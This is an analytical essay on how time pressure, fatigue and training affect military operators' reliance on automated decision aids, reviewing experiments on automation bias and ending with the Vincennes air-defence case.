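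Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reached a similar conclusion from 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, and neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, so they provide little evidence about how people use the most recent AI systems. Few of the tasks resembled a combat decision, and the displays varied so much that some could easily work despite the average result.

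Studies of why people accept wrong advice suggest what an explanation must do to be useful. In two earlier experiments from Manzey's laboratory, between 21 and 75 per cent of participants followed an aid's wrong diagnosis. Most of those who followed it had not checked all the relevant readings, and people who had never seen the aid fail checked less. Only a minority of those who made a full check still accepted the diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues examined such errors more closely and found that some people saw contradictory readings but discounted them, while others seemed to look at the readings without taking them in.

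An explanation can help people who would otherwise skip checking a recommendation by making it easier to check. In experiments with maze puzzles, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduced overreliance when they made the AI system's answer much easier to verify. Reading an explanation is often as much work as solving the problem, which may account for some of the disappointing results in other studies.

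The gunner in the Gulf War near miss recognised friendly vehicles by their glowing wheels. An aid that marked the wheels in his sight would have let him check them at a glance. If it had listed a dozen features and their weights, he might not have finished reading before the crew fired.

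## What time pressure does to reliance and decision time

An officer who approves a proposed target within ten seconds may have had only ten seconds to decide, a queue of other proposals to clear, or a radio to answer while he read. People call all of these time pressure, but they can affect his use of an automated aid in different ways.

### Deadlines, rates and competing tasks

A deadline limits the time for a single decision. The gunner in the earlier example faces a deadline, although he can't know when the other vehicle will fire. When decisions come at a high rate, each second an operator spends on one contact delays all those behind it, even if no single decision has a deadline. An operator with several tasks at once may have enough time for every decision and still miss things because he is looking elsewhere.

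Suppose that contacts reach a radar operator at random, one every ten seconds on average, and that he needs eight seconds for each on average, some taking far longer than others. If s is his average handling time and a is the average interval between arrivals, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time from a contact's arrival to his decision:

s ÷ (1 − s ÷ a) = 8 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 40 seconds

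Most of that time is spent waiting. If he spends one more second checking each contact, the average rises to 90 seconds. The same extra check would delay a gunner facing a single vehicle by only one second.

A deadline can increase reliance because the operator gathers less of his own evidence, which gives the advice more influence. It can also reduce reliance if consulting the aid takes time he doesn't have. BCIS sends its query as the gunner measures the range, so a deadline should do little to discourage its use. He would probably skip a system that he had to open and query himself. When decisions arrive at a high rate, an operator has reason to accept recommendations quickly, but also to switch off an aid whose false alarms lengthen his queue. Competing tasks can lead him to leave the work to the aid, or to overlook its advice along with everything else on the same screen.

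*Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues) summarises earlier research on how people cope when time is short. They work faster, drop the information they consider least important, or search less thoroughly. They also tend to stick with one way of solving a problem, even a poor one. A hurried crew may therefore keep whichever source it is used to checking first, the image or the aid, and drop the other.

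Operators may be right to rely more on an aid under time pressure. Suppose an aid is right 75 per cent of the time, while an operator is right 85 per cent of the time with ten seconds to look and 65 per cent with two. The operator should use his own judgment when he has ten seconds and follow the aid when he has two. An experimenter who knows only that he relied on the aid more when hurried cannot tell whether he made a mistake.

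### How a deadline changes the evidence a person needs

Psychologists often describe quick choices with evidence accumulation models. In these models, evidence for each possible answer builds up over time, and the person gives whichever answer first reaches a threshold (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2026, *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling*). A higher threshold makes decisions slower but more accurate, because random fluctuations in the evidence have time to average out.

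In an invented example, a gunner is looking at an enemy vehicle. Evidence for "enemy" builds up at 10 units a second, and evidence for "friend" at 6, because the vehicle looks somewhat like a friendly type. He decides when either total reaches a threshold of 30 units, so he decides "enemy" after three seconds. Suppose his last few contacts were all friendly, which gives "friend" a head start of 10 units. "Friend" would still need 3.3 seconds, so he gets the right answer. But if a deadline makes him lower the threshold to 15, "enemy" needs 1.5 seconds and "friend" only 0.8, so he wrongly decides "friend".

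People lower their thresholds when hurried, but time pressure can also speed up other parts of the process. In a laboratory choice task without an aid, *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty* found both lower thresholds and faster accumulation of evidence. According to *The time-course of distractor-based activation modulates effects of speed-accuracy tradeoffs*, an emphasis on speed can also make the physical response faster. A hurried operator may therefore save some time without losing accuracy.

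The threshold can also fall while someone is deciding. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* describes an experiment in which drivers chose whether to turn left across the path of an oncoming car. Most took longer to respond when the car would arrive later, even though a longer gap makes turning the easier choice. A model with a fixed threshold predicts the opposite, but a model whose threshold falls as the car gets closer could reproduce the result. A gunner watching an approaching vehicle faces a similar decision, since he sees more detail as it gets closer but has less time to act.

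### How advice enters the decision

Advice can add evidence for the recommended answer, or suppress the other answer by slowing the build-up of evidence for it. Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues measured both effects in a civilian task, simulated air traffic control (*Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, 2021). Each of their 24 participants judged whether the aircraft in 2,400 pairs would pass too close to each other. For half the pairs, an aid that was right 90 per cent of the time recommended an answer. The experimenters warned participants that accepting wrong advice would have much worse consequences for them than rejecting good advice. They then compared decisions made with the aid to decisions made without it on matched pairs.

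| | Aid's advice right | Aid's advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct decisions without the aid** | 89% | 89% |
| **Correct decisions with the aid** | 94% | 73% |
| **Time for a correct decision without the aid** | 2.03 s | 2.02 s |
| **Time for a correct decision with the aid** | 2.08 s | 2.48 s |

Correct advice made people more accurate but no faster, and wrong advice slowed even those who overruled it. Across all aided trials, accuracy was about 92 per cent, slightly better than either the people or the aid achieved alone, and correct decisions took about a tenth of a second longer than without the aid.

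These results fit a model in which the advice mainly suppressed the opposite answer and added only a little evidence for the answer it recommended. In the gunner example, suppose there is no head start, the threshold is 30, and a reading of "enemy" slows the build-up of evidence for "friend" from 6 units a second to 3. The gunner still needs three seconds to decide "enemy", but is less likely to choose wrongly. If a mistaken "friend" reading slows the build-up for "enemy" from 10 units a second to 7, the gunner still decides correctly but takes 4.3 seconds.

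A person who uses advice only in this way must look at the aircraft before acting on it, because he still needs evidence from them to reach a threshold. Strickland and colleagues suggest that this protected their participants against misuse. They also warn that an imperfect aid may cause unwelcome delays when time is very short. Their experiment did not test this, because participants always had eight seconds to judge each pair. They usually answered in about two seconds, and ran out of time on 0.17 per cent of trials.

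How people use advice also depends on how reliable the aid is. In the 2021 experiment, the aid was about as accurate as the participants. *Automated decision aids* (2023) tested aids of different reliability in the same kind of task. Participants treated the less reliable aids mainly as advisers, but counted the advice of highly reliable ones directly as evidence. The more participants did this, the more they tended to trust the aid.

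Advice that counts as evidence can speed up a decision, but it can also trigger one by itself. If a "hostile" label adds 5 units of evidence a second, a gunner who can't make out anything in his sight will reach a threshold of 30 after six seconds and a threshold of 15 after three. A deadline that lowers his threshold should therefore make it easier for a highly trusted aid's advice to trigger a decision by itself. This follows from the model, but confirming it would require an experiment that varies both the deadline and the aid's reliability.

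### Re-planning a missile strike in 90 seconds

Boussemart and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested time pressure in a simulated military task. Participants acted as strike planners, matching Tomahawk cruise missiles on several ships to a list of missions under rules about warheads, navigation equipment and priorities. They could do this by hand or use an automatic function, which produced a valid plan but usually not the best one. The researchers recruited 18 people, mostly students, and analysed results from 16.

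Each participant planned two strikes. In the calmer scenario, they had five minutes and no interruptions. In the other, new orders arrived after three and a half minutes and reversed the missions' priorities, which left 90 seconds to re-plan. The odds of calling the automation more often were about twice as high in the rushed scenario (95 per cent confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). Plan quality did not differ significantly between the two. Either the automation made up for the lost time, or the pressure was too mild to do much harm.

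The new orders also gave participants a second plan to make. Someone who called the automation once per plan would have called it once in the calmer scenario and twice in the rushed one, without relying on it more heavily. Experimenters could separate the effect of time pressure from that of the second plan by reversing the priorities in both scenarios and allowing ample time to re-plan in one of them. Participants could also change the automation's plan after calling it, so the number of calls doesn't show how often they accepted its plans.

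Participants' comments suggest that pressure can also cause disuse. Several said afterwards that they should have used the automation when the orders changed, but had been under too much pressure to think straight. This resembles what Beck and colleagues call a recognition error. Others had refused the automation throughout because they didn't know the algorithm or thought they could do better by hand. Most of these participants said learning to use it wasn't worth the effort, and they seemed to suffer most when the orders changed.

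The best result in the rushed scenario came from a participant who considered the automatic plan good enough, called it up after the new orders arrived and then changed the assignment of two missiles. One person's success proves little, but it shows how an aid can save time while leaving the final decision to the operator. This approach worked because every automatic plan obeyed the hard rules, so a planner who ran out of time still had a usable plan, whereas an operator given a wrong target identification has no such fallback.

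### When attention is elsewhere

The strike planners had one task and too little time for it. Even without a deadline, operators can fail to monitor an automated system closely enough, a failure researchers call complacency. In Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's 1993 flight simulation, complacency appeared only when people also had two manual tasks to do.

Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concludes that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. The review argues that automation bias depends on similar processes, which could explain why some of Manzey's participants looked at readings that contradicted a diagnosis without taking them in. If so, an operator who is made to open the right display may still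 not notice what is on it.

Looking elsewhere can also be sensible. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes models in which people's attention to a source depends on the value of its information and the time and effort needed to get it. If an aid fails once in 200 contacts and a check takes five seconds, an operator who checks every contact will spend about 17 minutes for each failure he finds. That time is well spent if the failure would have killed a friendly crew and he had nothing more urgent to do, but it may not be if he was also watching for incoming missiles.

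Later research has challenged the idea that people over-rely on automation only when they have a second task. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a 2017 paper by Lyell and others reported automation bias in people with only one task and suggested that difficulty verifying the advice may contribute to it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested medical software that warns of prescribing errors. Participants missed errors when the software gave no warning and acted on warnings that were wrong, but neither interruptions nor more complex tasks affected how often they did so. A brief interruption is less demanding than two continuous manual tasks, so this does not overturn the 1993 result. It does suggest that removing an operator's other tasks will not be enough to prevent over-reliance if the advice remains hard to check.

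An extra task can make people more cautious. Strickland, Boag and colleagues re-analysed an air-traffic experiment in which participants sometimes had to remember to give a special response to aircraft with certain call signs. With this memory task, participants required more evidence before making their ordinary decisions, whether or not they had automated advice. The advice also added less direct evidence with the memory task than without it, although it was unclear whether it added any in either case. The kind of extra task probably matters more than the number of tasks, because a second display draws a person's eyes away from the aircraft, while remembering a call sign does not.

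### AI advice against a countdown

Experiments that impose a deadline have found conflicting effects on reliance. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Rice and others in which people depended more on automation under time constraints, and a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey in which they relied on it less. In Rosbach and colleagues' own experiment, 28 people who work in pathology, most with over 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they judged the same images with estimates from an AI system. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

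| | No time limit | Ten-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Average error without AI (percentage points)** | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| **Average error with AI (percentage points)** | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| **Correct judgments overturned after wrong AI advice** | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| **Average error in those cases (percentage points)** | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| **Reliance on the AI (0 = none, 1 = complete)** | 0.48 | 0.54 |

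The researchers counted a judgment as correct if it put the image on the right side of 25 per cent, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. By this measure, automation bias occurred in about 7 per cent of cases with or without the countdown. When it occurred, the estimates were eight points further from the truth under the countdown. This second finding is tentative because it rests on 19 cases in each condition, which varied so much that the difference could easily be chance.

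The pathologists relied more on the AI under the countdown, and the increase was statistically significant. This may have been reasonable, because their own estimates were worse when they had less time. With the AI and ten seconds, their estimates were on average closer to the truth than they had been without the AI and with no time limit. Reliance can also grow without more judgments being overturned. A pathologist who lowers an estimate from 60 to 45 per cent because of the AI has relied on it, but the estimate is still above the 25 per cent line.

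Some of the overturned judgments may have had nothing to do with the AI. An expert who puts an image at 27 per cent one week might put it at 23 per cent two weeks later without any advice. A group that judged the images twice without AI would have shown how often that happens. The experiment also used a countdown, whereas Rosbach and colleagues note that pathologists are usually hurried by the number of cases they have to get through.

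In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave members of the public reasoning puzzles and an optional AI chatbot, and secretly controlled whether the chatbot's answers were right or wrong. In their first experiment, which had no time limit, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without a chatbot when its answers were right, and 15 points lower when they were wrong. In the second, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, all 485 participants had the chatbot, and half had a strict limit of 30 seconds per puzzle.

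*There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026), an opinion article in a student newspaper, states that the time limit roughly tripled the odds that people would follow a faulty chatbot instead of overriding it. Shaw and Nave's own abstract makes a more limited claim. It reports that the chatbot offset some of the negative effect of time pressure when it was right, and reduced accuracy under all conditions when it was wrong.

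Gupta puts the share who followed wrong advice at about three-quarters, or odds of 3 to 1. Tripling those odds to 9 to 1 would raise the share to 90 per cent, not triple the number of people. The total number who follow wrong advice also depends on how many consult the chatbot, which a time limit could reduce because typing a question uses up some of the 30 seconds. In a hypothetical group of 100 people facing a faulty chatbot, 60 might consult it without a limit and 45 of them follow it. With a limit, 40 might consult it and 36 of them follow it. The odds of following it would triple among those who consulted it, but the number of people following wrong advice would fall from 45 to 36.

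The pathologists automatically saw the AI's estimate beside the image, and they could move part of the way towards it. The puzzle solvers had to ask for an answer and then mostly accept or reject it. An officer reviewing targets sees the proposal without asking, as the pathologists did, but he must approve or refuse it. He would therefore have neither the delay that may keep hurried people from asking nor the option of a compromise. Neither experiment exposed anyone to danger or showed how much a trained officer's caution would offset these disadvantages.

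### When an aid saves time

*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports two experiments in which participants sorted shapes with and without automated cues. Valid cues made them more efficient than invalid ones, especially on difficult items. The gain was less apparent when cues of different reliability came in random order, so an operator who switches between reliable and unreliable aids may save less time than tests of the reliable aid alone suggest.

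A fair comparison of decision times covers the whole period from when the contact appears until nobody has to come back to the decision. That includes reading the advice, checking it, resolving disagreements and recovering from errors. Timing only the operator's first response leaves out much of this work.

In an invented example, an operator takes ten seconds to make each decision alone. With an aid, he takes six seconds when he agrees with it (80 per cent of the time) and 18 seconds when he disagrees and has to look again, so his average is 8.4 seconds. He makes an error in 10 per cent of the decisions he takes alone, and each error takes another 60 seconds to notice and correct.

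| Average seconds per decision | Without the aid (10% errors) | With the aid (8% errors) | With the aid (15% errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reaching the decision** | 10.0 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| **Correcting errors** | 6.0 | 4.8 | 9.0 |
| **Total** | 16.0 | 13.2 | 17.4 |

The aid saves 2.8 seconds per decision if it reduces errors to 8 per cent, but adds 1.4 seconds if it leads operators to make more mistakes. A test that timed only the decisions on which the operator and the aid agreed would show a saving of four seconds. The calculation also assumes that someone can correct the error. A missile strike on a friendly aircraft cannot be undone, so it should be counted as harm rather than as lost time.

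An operator with a deadline also needs to know how long the slowest decisions take. If the operator in this example had 15 seconds for each contact, he would always finish in time on his own, but with the aid he would run out of time on one contact in five, because disagreements take him 18 seconds. He needs a rule for those cases in advance, such as holding fire unless the contact is attacking. An operator with a long queue and no deadline for individual contacts would benefit from the aid's lower average decision time, as long as the aid did not cause too many errors.

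An aid may be worth having even if it saves no time, because it can free an operator with several tasks to attend to something else. But he may misjudge how long he takes. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) found that AI help always reduced people's effort but not always the time they took, although the tasks felt shorter. A unit that wants to know whether its aid makes it faster should therefore use times from the system's log instead of the crew's estimates.

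## What experiments with military personnel show

Most of the experiments described so far used students. Military personnel might use an aid better because they have practised making decisions under pressure, or worse because they have learned to trust issued equipment and follow procedure. Researchers have since tested cadets, Army aviators, drone operators and officers, though seldom on a task like the gunner's.

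### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians. In May 2025 the director of a compulsory course invited 529 cadets to take a survey for a tiny amount of course credit, and 45 per cent completed it. The civilians had taken the same test in 2022, as part of a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). The comparison included only civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university.

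Participants had to identify aircraft as belonging to their own country's military or an adversary's by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five aircraft with feedback and no time limit. They then judged ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some features partly or wholly hidden. After most answers, they received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained for these conditions or as still in testing and training. The advice was right or wrong at random.

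The main results are for AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. The two groups rejected correct advice almost equally often, in 44.4 and 45.1 per cent of trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust in algorithms was better calibrated. They suggest that military education may be the reason but say they cannot prove it.

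### What the percentages count

These percentages are based on 516 trials for the cadets and 1,592 for the civilians. Those totals match the number of easier rounds with any AI advice, right or wrong. For example, the 236 cadets had five easier rounds each and got AI advice in 44 per cent of rounds, which gives about 519. About half of these trials must therefore have involved right advice, which could not cause this kind of error. The researchers' regression covers only trials with wrong advice, and it predicts that cadets follow that advice 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent. Cadets still do about twice as well, but the 3.9 per cent figure understates their chance of accepting a wrong recommendation by about half.

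The figures for rejecting right advice have a more serious problem. The researchers counted a participant as following advice only if he changed his answer to match it, so the rejections seem to include people whose first answer was already right. If half the trials involved right advice, both groups "rejected" about 90 per cent of it, which is hard to believe unless most participants already agreed with it.

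A rough reconstruction shows how much this matters. It assumes that exactly half the advice was right and that first answers were as accurate as in practice (77 per cent for cadets and 52 per cent for civilians).

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| **Trials with wrong advice** | 258 | 796 |
| **First answer right, so the advice could mislead** | 199 | 414 |
| **Changed to the wrong answer** | 20 (10%) | 143 (35%) |
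| **Trials with right advice** | 258 | 796 |
| **First answer wrong, so the advice could help** | 59 | 382 |
| **Kept the wrong answer** | 30 (51%) | 304 (80%) |

On these assumptions the cadets did better in both respects, a stronger conclusion than the researchers draw. But the estimate is fragile, because in the practice rounds there was no time limit and nothing was hidden. If both groups' first answers had been right 65 per cent of the time, cadets would have kept 68 per cent of their wrong answers when the advice was right and civilians 72 per cent, which is little difference. The published percentages therefore don't show that the two groups were equally averse to algorithms. Kahn and colleagues point out that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the AI.

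### Whether the cadets were better calibrated

People who are good at a task have reason to keep their own answers, whatever they think of AI. The cadets were good at this task, while the civilians did little better than guessing during practice. Horowitz and Kahn found that, among the 9,000 adults, those with a perfect practice score changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got every practice aircraft wrong.

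The cadets still do better after the regression adjusts for practice scores. However, five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. Someone who is right 60 per cent of the time in the long run has a one-in-three chance of getting at least four out of five. Adjusting for such a score removes only part of the difference in skill, and some of the rest may look like better judgment about AI.

The cadets also changed their answers about as rarely for a human analyst (6.1 per cent of the time) as for an AI (6.5 per cent). Civilians did so 11.1 and 12.1 per cent of the time, respectively. Elsewhere in the paper the overall rates are about twice as high, at 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for civilians, but the contrast between the groups is similar. The cadets may have rarely deferred to either adviser simply because they were confident in their own judgement.

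The advice was right only about half the time, however the experimenters described it. With two possible answers, that is no better than chance, so the best policy was to ignore the advice. The cadets came closer to this than the civilians did, but still relied on the advice slightly too much given its real accuracy. Participants did not know that accuracy, however, and those who had just read that an adviser was extensively tested and trained for the task had good reason to follow it often. The cadets seldom did, so they may have relied on it too little given what they had been told.

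The best evidence for the researchers' conclusion is that the cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5 per cent of trials) than when it was not (4.6 per cent). The civilians changed theirs about equally often in both cases (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). The cadets were therefore more sensitive to information about reliability, which is part of what calibration requires. To find out whether they rely on an aid to the right degree, experimenters would have to use aids that actually differ in accuracy and compare each participant's choices with the best policy for each aid.

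The design also limits which errors could appear. Participants gave an answer before seeing any advice, which officers who review a machine's proposals usually do not do. They could change an answer only after receiving advice, so the experiment could not detect omission errors, such as overlooking an aircraft that the system failed to flag. A cadet who rarely accepts a wrong label may still make such errors.

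### Knowledge of AI and military education

Horowitz and Kahn had expected people who knew a little about AI to be more likely to over-rely on it than people who knew nothing about it. They scored each person's "AI background" from quiz questions, exposure to the subject and experience with programming and AI applications. People with the lowest scores had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance was 25 per cent for people with middling scores and 16 per cent for those with the highest. The researchers liken this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it.

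Changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake, so this curve does not show who misused the AI. Among people who had done badly when practising, the share of changes that were improvements rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased. Those with more AI background seem to have been better at telling good advice from bad, or at least at recognising their own mistakes. The curve is uncertain at high levels of AI background because few respondents had that much, and three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on a scale that runs to 1.

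West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and 14 per cent of them answered both quiz questions correctly, compared with 0.3 per cent of the 9,000 civilian adults. Kahn and colleagues infer that the cadets are further along the curve from the earlier survey, where people rely on AI more sensibly. But they weighted the components of the score differently this time and added technical degrees, so the cadets' average of 0.41 can't be placed on that curve. AI background also did not predict who followed wrong advice once their regression allowed for the difference between cadets and civilians, so this measure of AI knowledge doesn't explain why the cadets followed wrong advice less often.

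Many other things could explain the difference between the cadets and the civilians. West Point selects its cadets. Men made up 72 per cent of the cadets but 43 per cent of the civilians, who came from nine countries. Cadets answering an invitation from their course director may also have tried harder than members of the public answering a commercial survey.

The surveys were also three years apart. In that time, chatbots came into everyday use and many students saw them make mistakes with confidence. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap hardly matters, because recognising an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and the average person still knows little about AI. But they also attribute some of the cadets' higher AI scores to greater exposure since 2022. Repeating the test with civilians today would show how much of the difference is due to the gap between the surveys.

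To test the effect of military education itself, an academy could randomly assign cadets to take a course on decision-support systems this term or next, then test both groups between terms. Researchers should record cadets' answers before and after they see the advice, to separate errors the advice caused from errors it failed to correct. They should also check whether the course improved cadets' judgment of the aid or only their skill at identifying aircraft. More skilled cadets would make fewer mistakes when the advice is wrong, but they might be no better prepared for an aid that is more accurate than they are.

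### What aviators said and what they did

The cadets and civilians reported similar trust in AI (0.61 and 0.59 on the scale), but the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. An Army laboratory found a similar mismatch among experienced pilots. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) tested 17 Army aviators with an average of almost 2,200 flight hours. For about five minutes at a time, they had to monitor systems, handle communications, track a target and manage resources simultaneously. They could hand any of these tasks to automation at any time, and they received a prompt inviting them to do so if their performance dropped below a threshold.

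Ranes and colleagues use "compliance" to mean switching the automation on after a prompt, "delegation" to mean switching it on unprompted, and "reliance" to mean the share of time it was on. Alarm researchers use "compliance" and "reliance" more narrowly.

The aviators filled in a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust automation before the trials, and another about their trust in this system after each trial. Those who were more trusting in general also trusted this system more, but neither score predicted how much they used it. Their use depended more on the task. They delegated resource management in 59 of 68 trials and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They accepted prompts more often when they reported a higher workload. Automation also tended to stay on longer when they had switched it on without a prompt.

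The experiment had only 17 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate link between an aviator's general trust and his use of the system. The survey of 9,000 adults found that people with the least trust in AI were more inclined to reject its advice. Trust probably has some influence, but too little for a commander to predict a particular crew's behavior from a questionnaire. Records of when the crew switched the automation on and what they checked first would be a better guide.

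Each additional ten percentage points of time with the automation on was associated with a score about one point higher. Greater use was not associated with lower reported workload, however. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept watching the automation even when it was working well. Alternatively, aviators may have turned it on when they were busiest. If it then reduced their workload, the two effects could cancel out. Because aviators chose when to use the automation, the experiment cannot show which explanation is right or prove that the automation caused the better scores.

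The automation was 70 per cent reliable in some trials and 90 per cent in others, and the aviators used it about equally in both. Using it equally was a mistake only for an aviator whose manual accuracy lay between those two levels. These tasks differ from combat identification because an aviator who hands over tracking can watch the result and take the task back, whereas a gunner who has fired on a wrong identification cannot undo the shot.

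### Drone operators at the end of a long day

The Army's drone operators worked with a system much closer to a targeting aid. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues put 22 of them through an hour-long mission on the Army's simulator. Their main task was to find a wanted person in an area crowded with civilians. Meanwhile, an automated system reported the positions of enemy armoured vehicles, and the operators had to confirm or deny each report before the alert disappeared. The system was 90 per cent accurate for half of the operators and 70 per cent accurate for the rest.

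Two standard trust questionnaires showed no significant difference between the groups, but some individual questions did. Operators with the better system agreed more strongly that they believed the system rather than themselves when uncertain. The researchers had hoped to create a large difference in trust for use in later studies and concluded that their method did not work. They recorded how operators used the system but report only the trust ratings, so the study does not show whether the operators accepted false reports.

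The sessions began at about six in the evening, after a duty day of more than 12 hours. The operators who felt most tired trusted the good system much more than the poor one, while the least tired hardly distinguished between them. One would expect the opposite if tired people relied on any automation available. Wilson and colleagues cite other experiments in which tired or sleep-deprived people became more sensitive to an aid's failures. They suggest that watching an unreliable aid is extra work, which tired people drop to save effort for their own decisions.

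The result is suggestive at best. Three levels of tiredness and two of accuracy make six groups, averaging fewer than four people each. The researchers also used tiredness ratings from after the mission, so an hour of chasing false alerts could have caused the tiredness, rather than tiredness affecting trust.

Operators may reject automation for reasons that such an experiment doesn't capture. Wilson and colleagues give the example of Army operators who follow a complicated checklist to land the Shadow drone by hand, although its automatic landing system is highly reliable. If the operators do this knowing that the automatic landing is safer, they are making an intent error.

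### Officers judging systems and strikes

Officers often decide whether a unit should have a system at all, which is different from deciding whether to act on one of its recommendations. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) used a conjoint experiment to study what shapes military trust in AI for strategic-level decisions. In this type of survey, the researcher randomly varies several features of an imagined system and measures how each one changes people's answers. The participants were officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, according to the conference abstract *AI, Trust, and the War-Room* (2025).

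Lushenko found that technical, operational and oversight considerations all shaped the officers' trust. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), an article on how service members regard fighting alongside AI, reports much the same pattern, with trust depending on the machines' technical specifications, perceived effectiveness and regulatory oversight. Because such experiments vary these features at random, they can show what causes people to say they trust a system, but not what the same people would do when given a recommendation.

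Lushenko (2023) warns in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers may endorse systems they do not trust. A crew could then receive an aid that its commander approved but doubts, and would be wrong to treat his approval as evidence that the aid is reliable.

A much larger Israeli study tested a task closer to the decision to attack. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information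 eliminated this gap. The abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), describes the result as strong evidence of algorithmic aversion, contrary to fears of automation bias.

This comparison is between two sources of advice, so it does not measure misuse or disuse directly. Suppose that 80 per cent of participants approve a strike on a human officer's information and 70 per cent on the machine's. The gap can show a preference for human sources, but participants may still over-rely on both. They may have examined neither source carefully, and 70 per cent could still be far too many. Also, a refusal is an error only if the strike was justified.

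The effect of extra detail can also be interpreted in more than one way. The researchers say that explanations led people to evaluate the system's recommendations more thoughtfully. But explanations can also make people more willing to accept wrong answers, as they did in civilian experiments. To show that detail improves targeting decisions, an experiment would have to include demonstrably wrong recommendations and measure whether people reject more of them when given extra detail. Shereshevsky describes the work as a single study with clear limitations.

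The Israeli and West Point results may differ because the tasks did. The Israelis were deciding whether to approve a lethal strike and could see the collateral damage it might cause, while the cadets were identifying an aircraft. Military personnel may well treat an AI and a human analyst alike when identifying something, yet want a human source before approving a killing.

A study published by the Australian Army Research Centre placed participants in realistic simulations involving lethal force and recorded what they did, rather than surveying them. Its researchers concluded that people may not always consider a decision-support system's data, although most work in the field assumes that they do. Someone who has not considered a recommendation has neither trusted nor distrusted it, so explaining its accuracy would do little to change their behaviour.

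### What these experiments leave untested

None of these studies observed an experienced crew using its own weapon system against targets it believed to be real. The aviators were experienced but used a general-purpose simulation. The drone operators had a realistic console but used an unfamiliar aid for an hour. A crew that has worked with an identification device for months will have seen it fail, heard stories about it from other crews and perhaps developed shortcuts, any of which could lead to misuse or disuse.

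Fatigue is easier to study than fear, because crews already lose sleep on exercises, while experimenters cannot ethically put people in mortal danger. Researchers could test crews on their usual simulator before and after a sleepless night, mixing a few wrong recommendations in with the right ones. They would need to record what each crew looked at and how long it took, as well as whether it fired. Exercise organisers have been reluctant to accept such changes, as Bryant found in Canada, but simulator training sessions might be easier to adapt.

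Real consequences may change behaviour in ways that no simulator reproduces. The cadets lost nothing if they misidentified an aircraft, and their bonus credit did not depend on accuracy. An operator who might kill a friendly pilot has a strong reason to check, but if he believes a missile is coming towards him, he may also feel he has no time to.

The participants also decided as individuals, while most operators work under orders and established procedures. Kahn and colleagues note that if a procedure requires personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the organisation rather than operator bias. Cadets who resist wrong advice when they are free to choose might still follow it if their unit's standing instructions required it.

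## Air defence: modes set in advance and decisions made in minutes

Air-defence crews depend heavily on standing instructions. A missile can arrive within minutes of appearing on radar, so commanders largely decide in advance whether to rely on automation. They choose the system's operating mode, the criteria a radar contact must meet before a crew may engage it, and who may fire.

All three choices mattered aboard the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The fullest account is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which contains Rear Admiral William Fogarty's report and his superiors' comments on it. One of the ship's close-in guns was in automatic mode with a "hold fire" setting on, and the captain himself had to turn a key to launch the long-range missiles. The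 criteria for firing were fairly permissive. After an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the US frigate *Stark* in 1987, American commanders told captains in the Gulf that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing.

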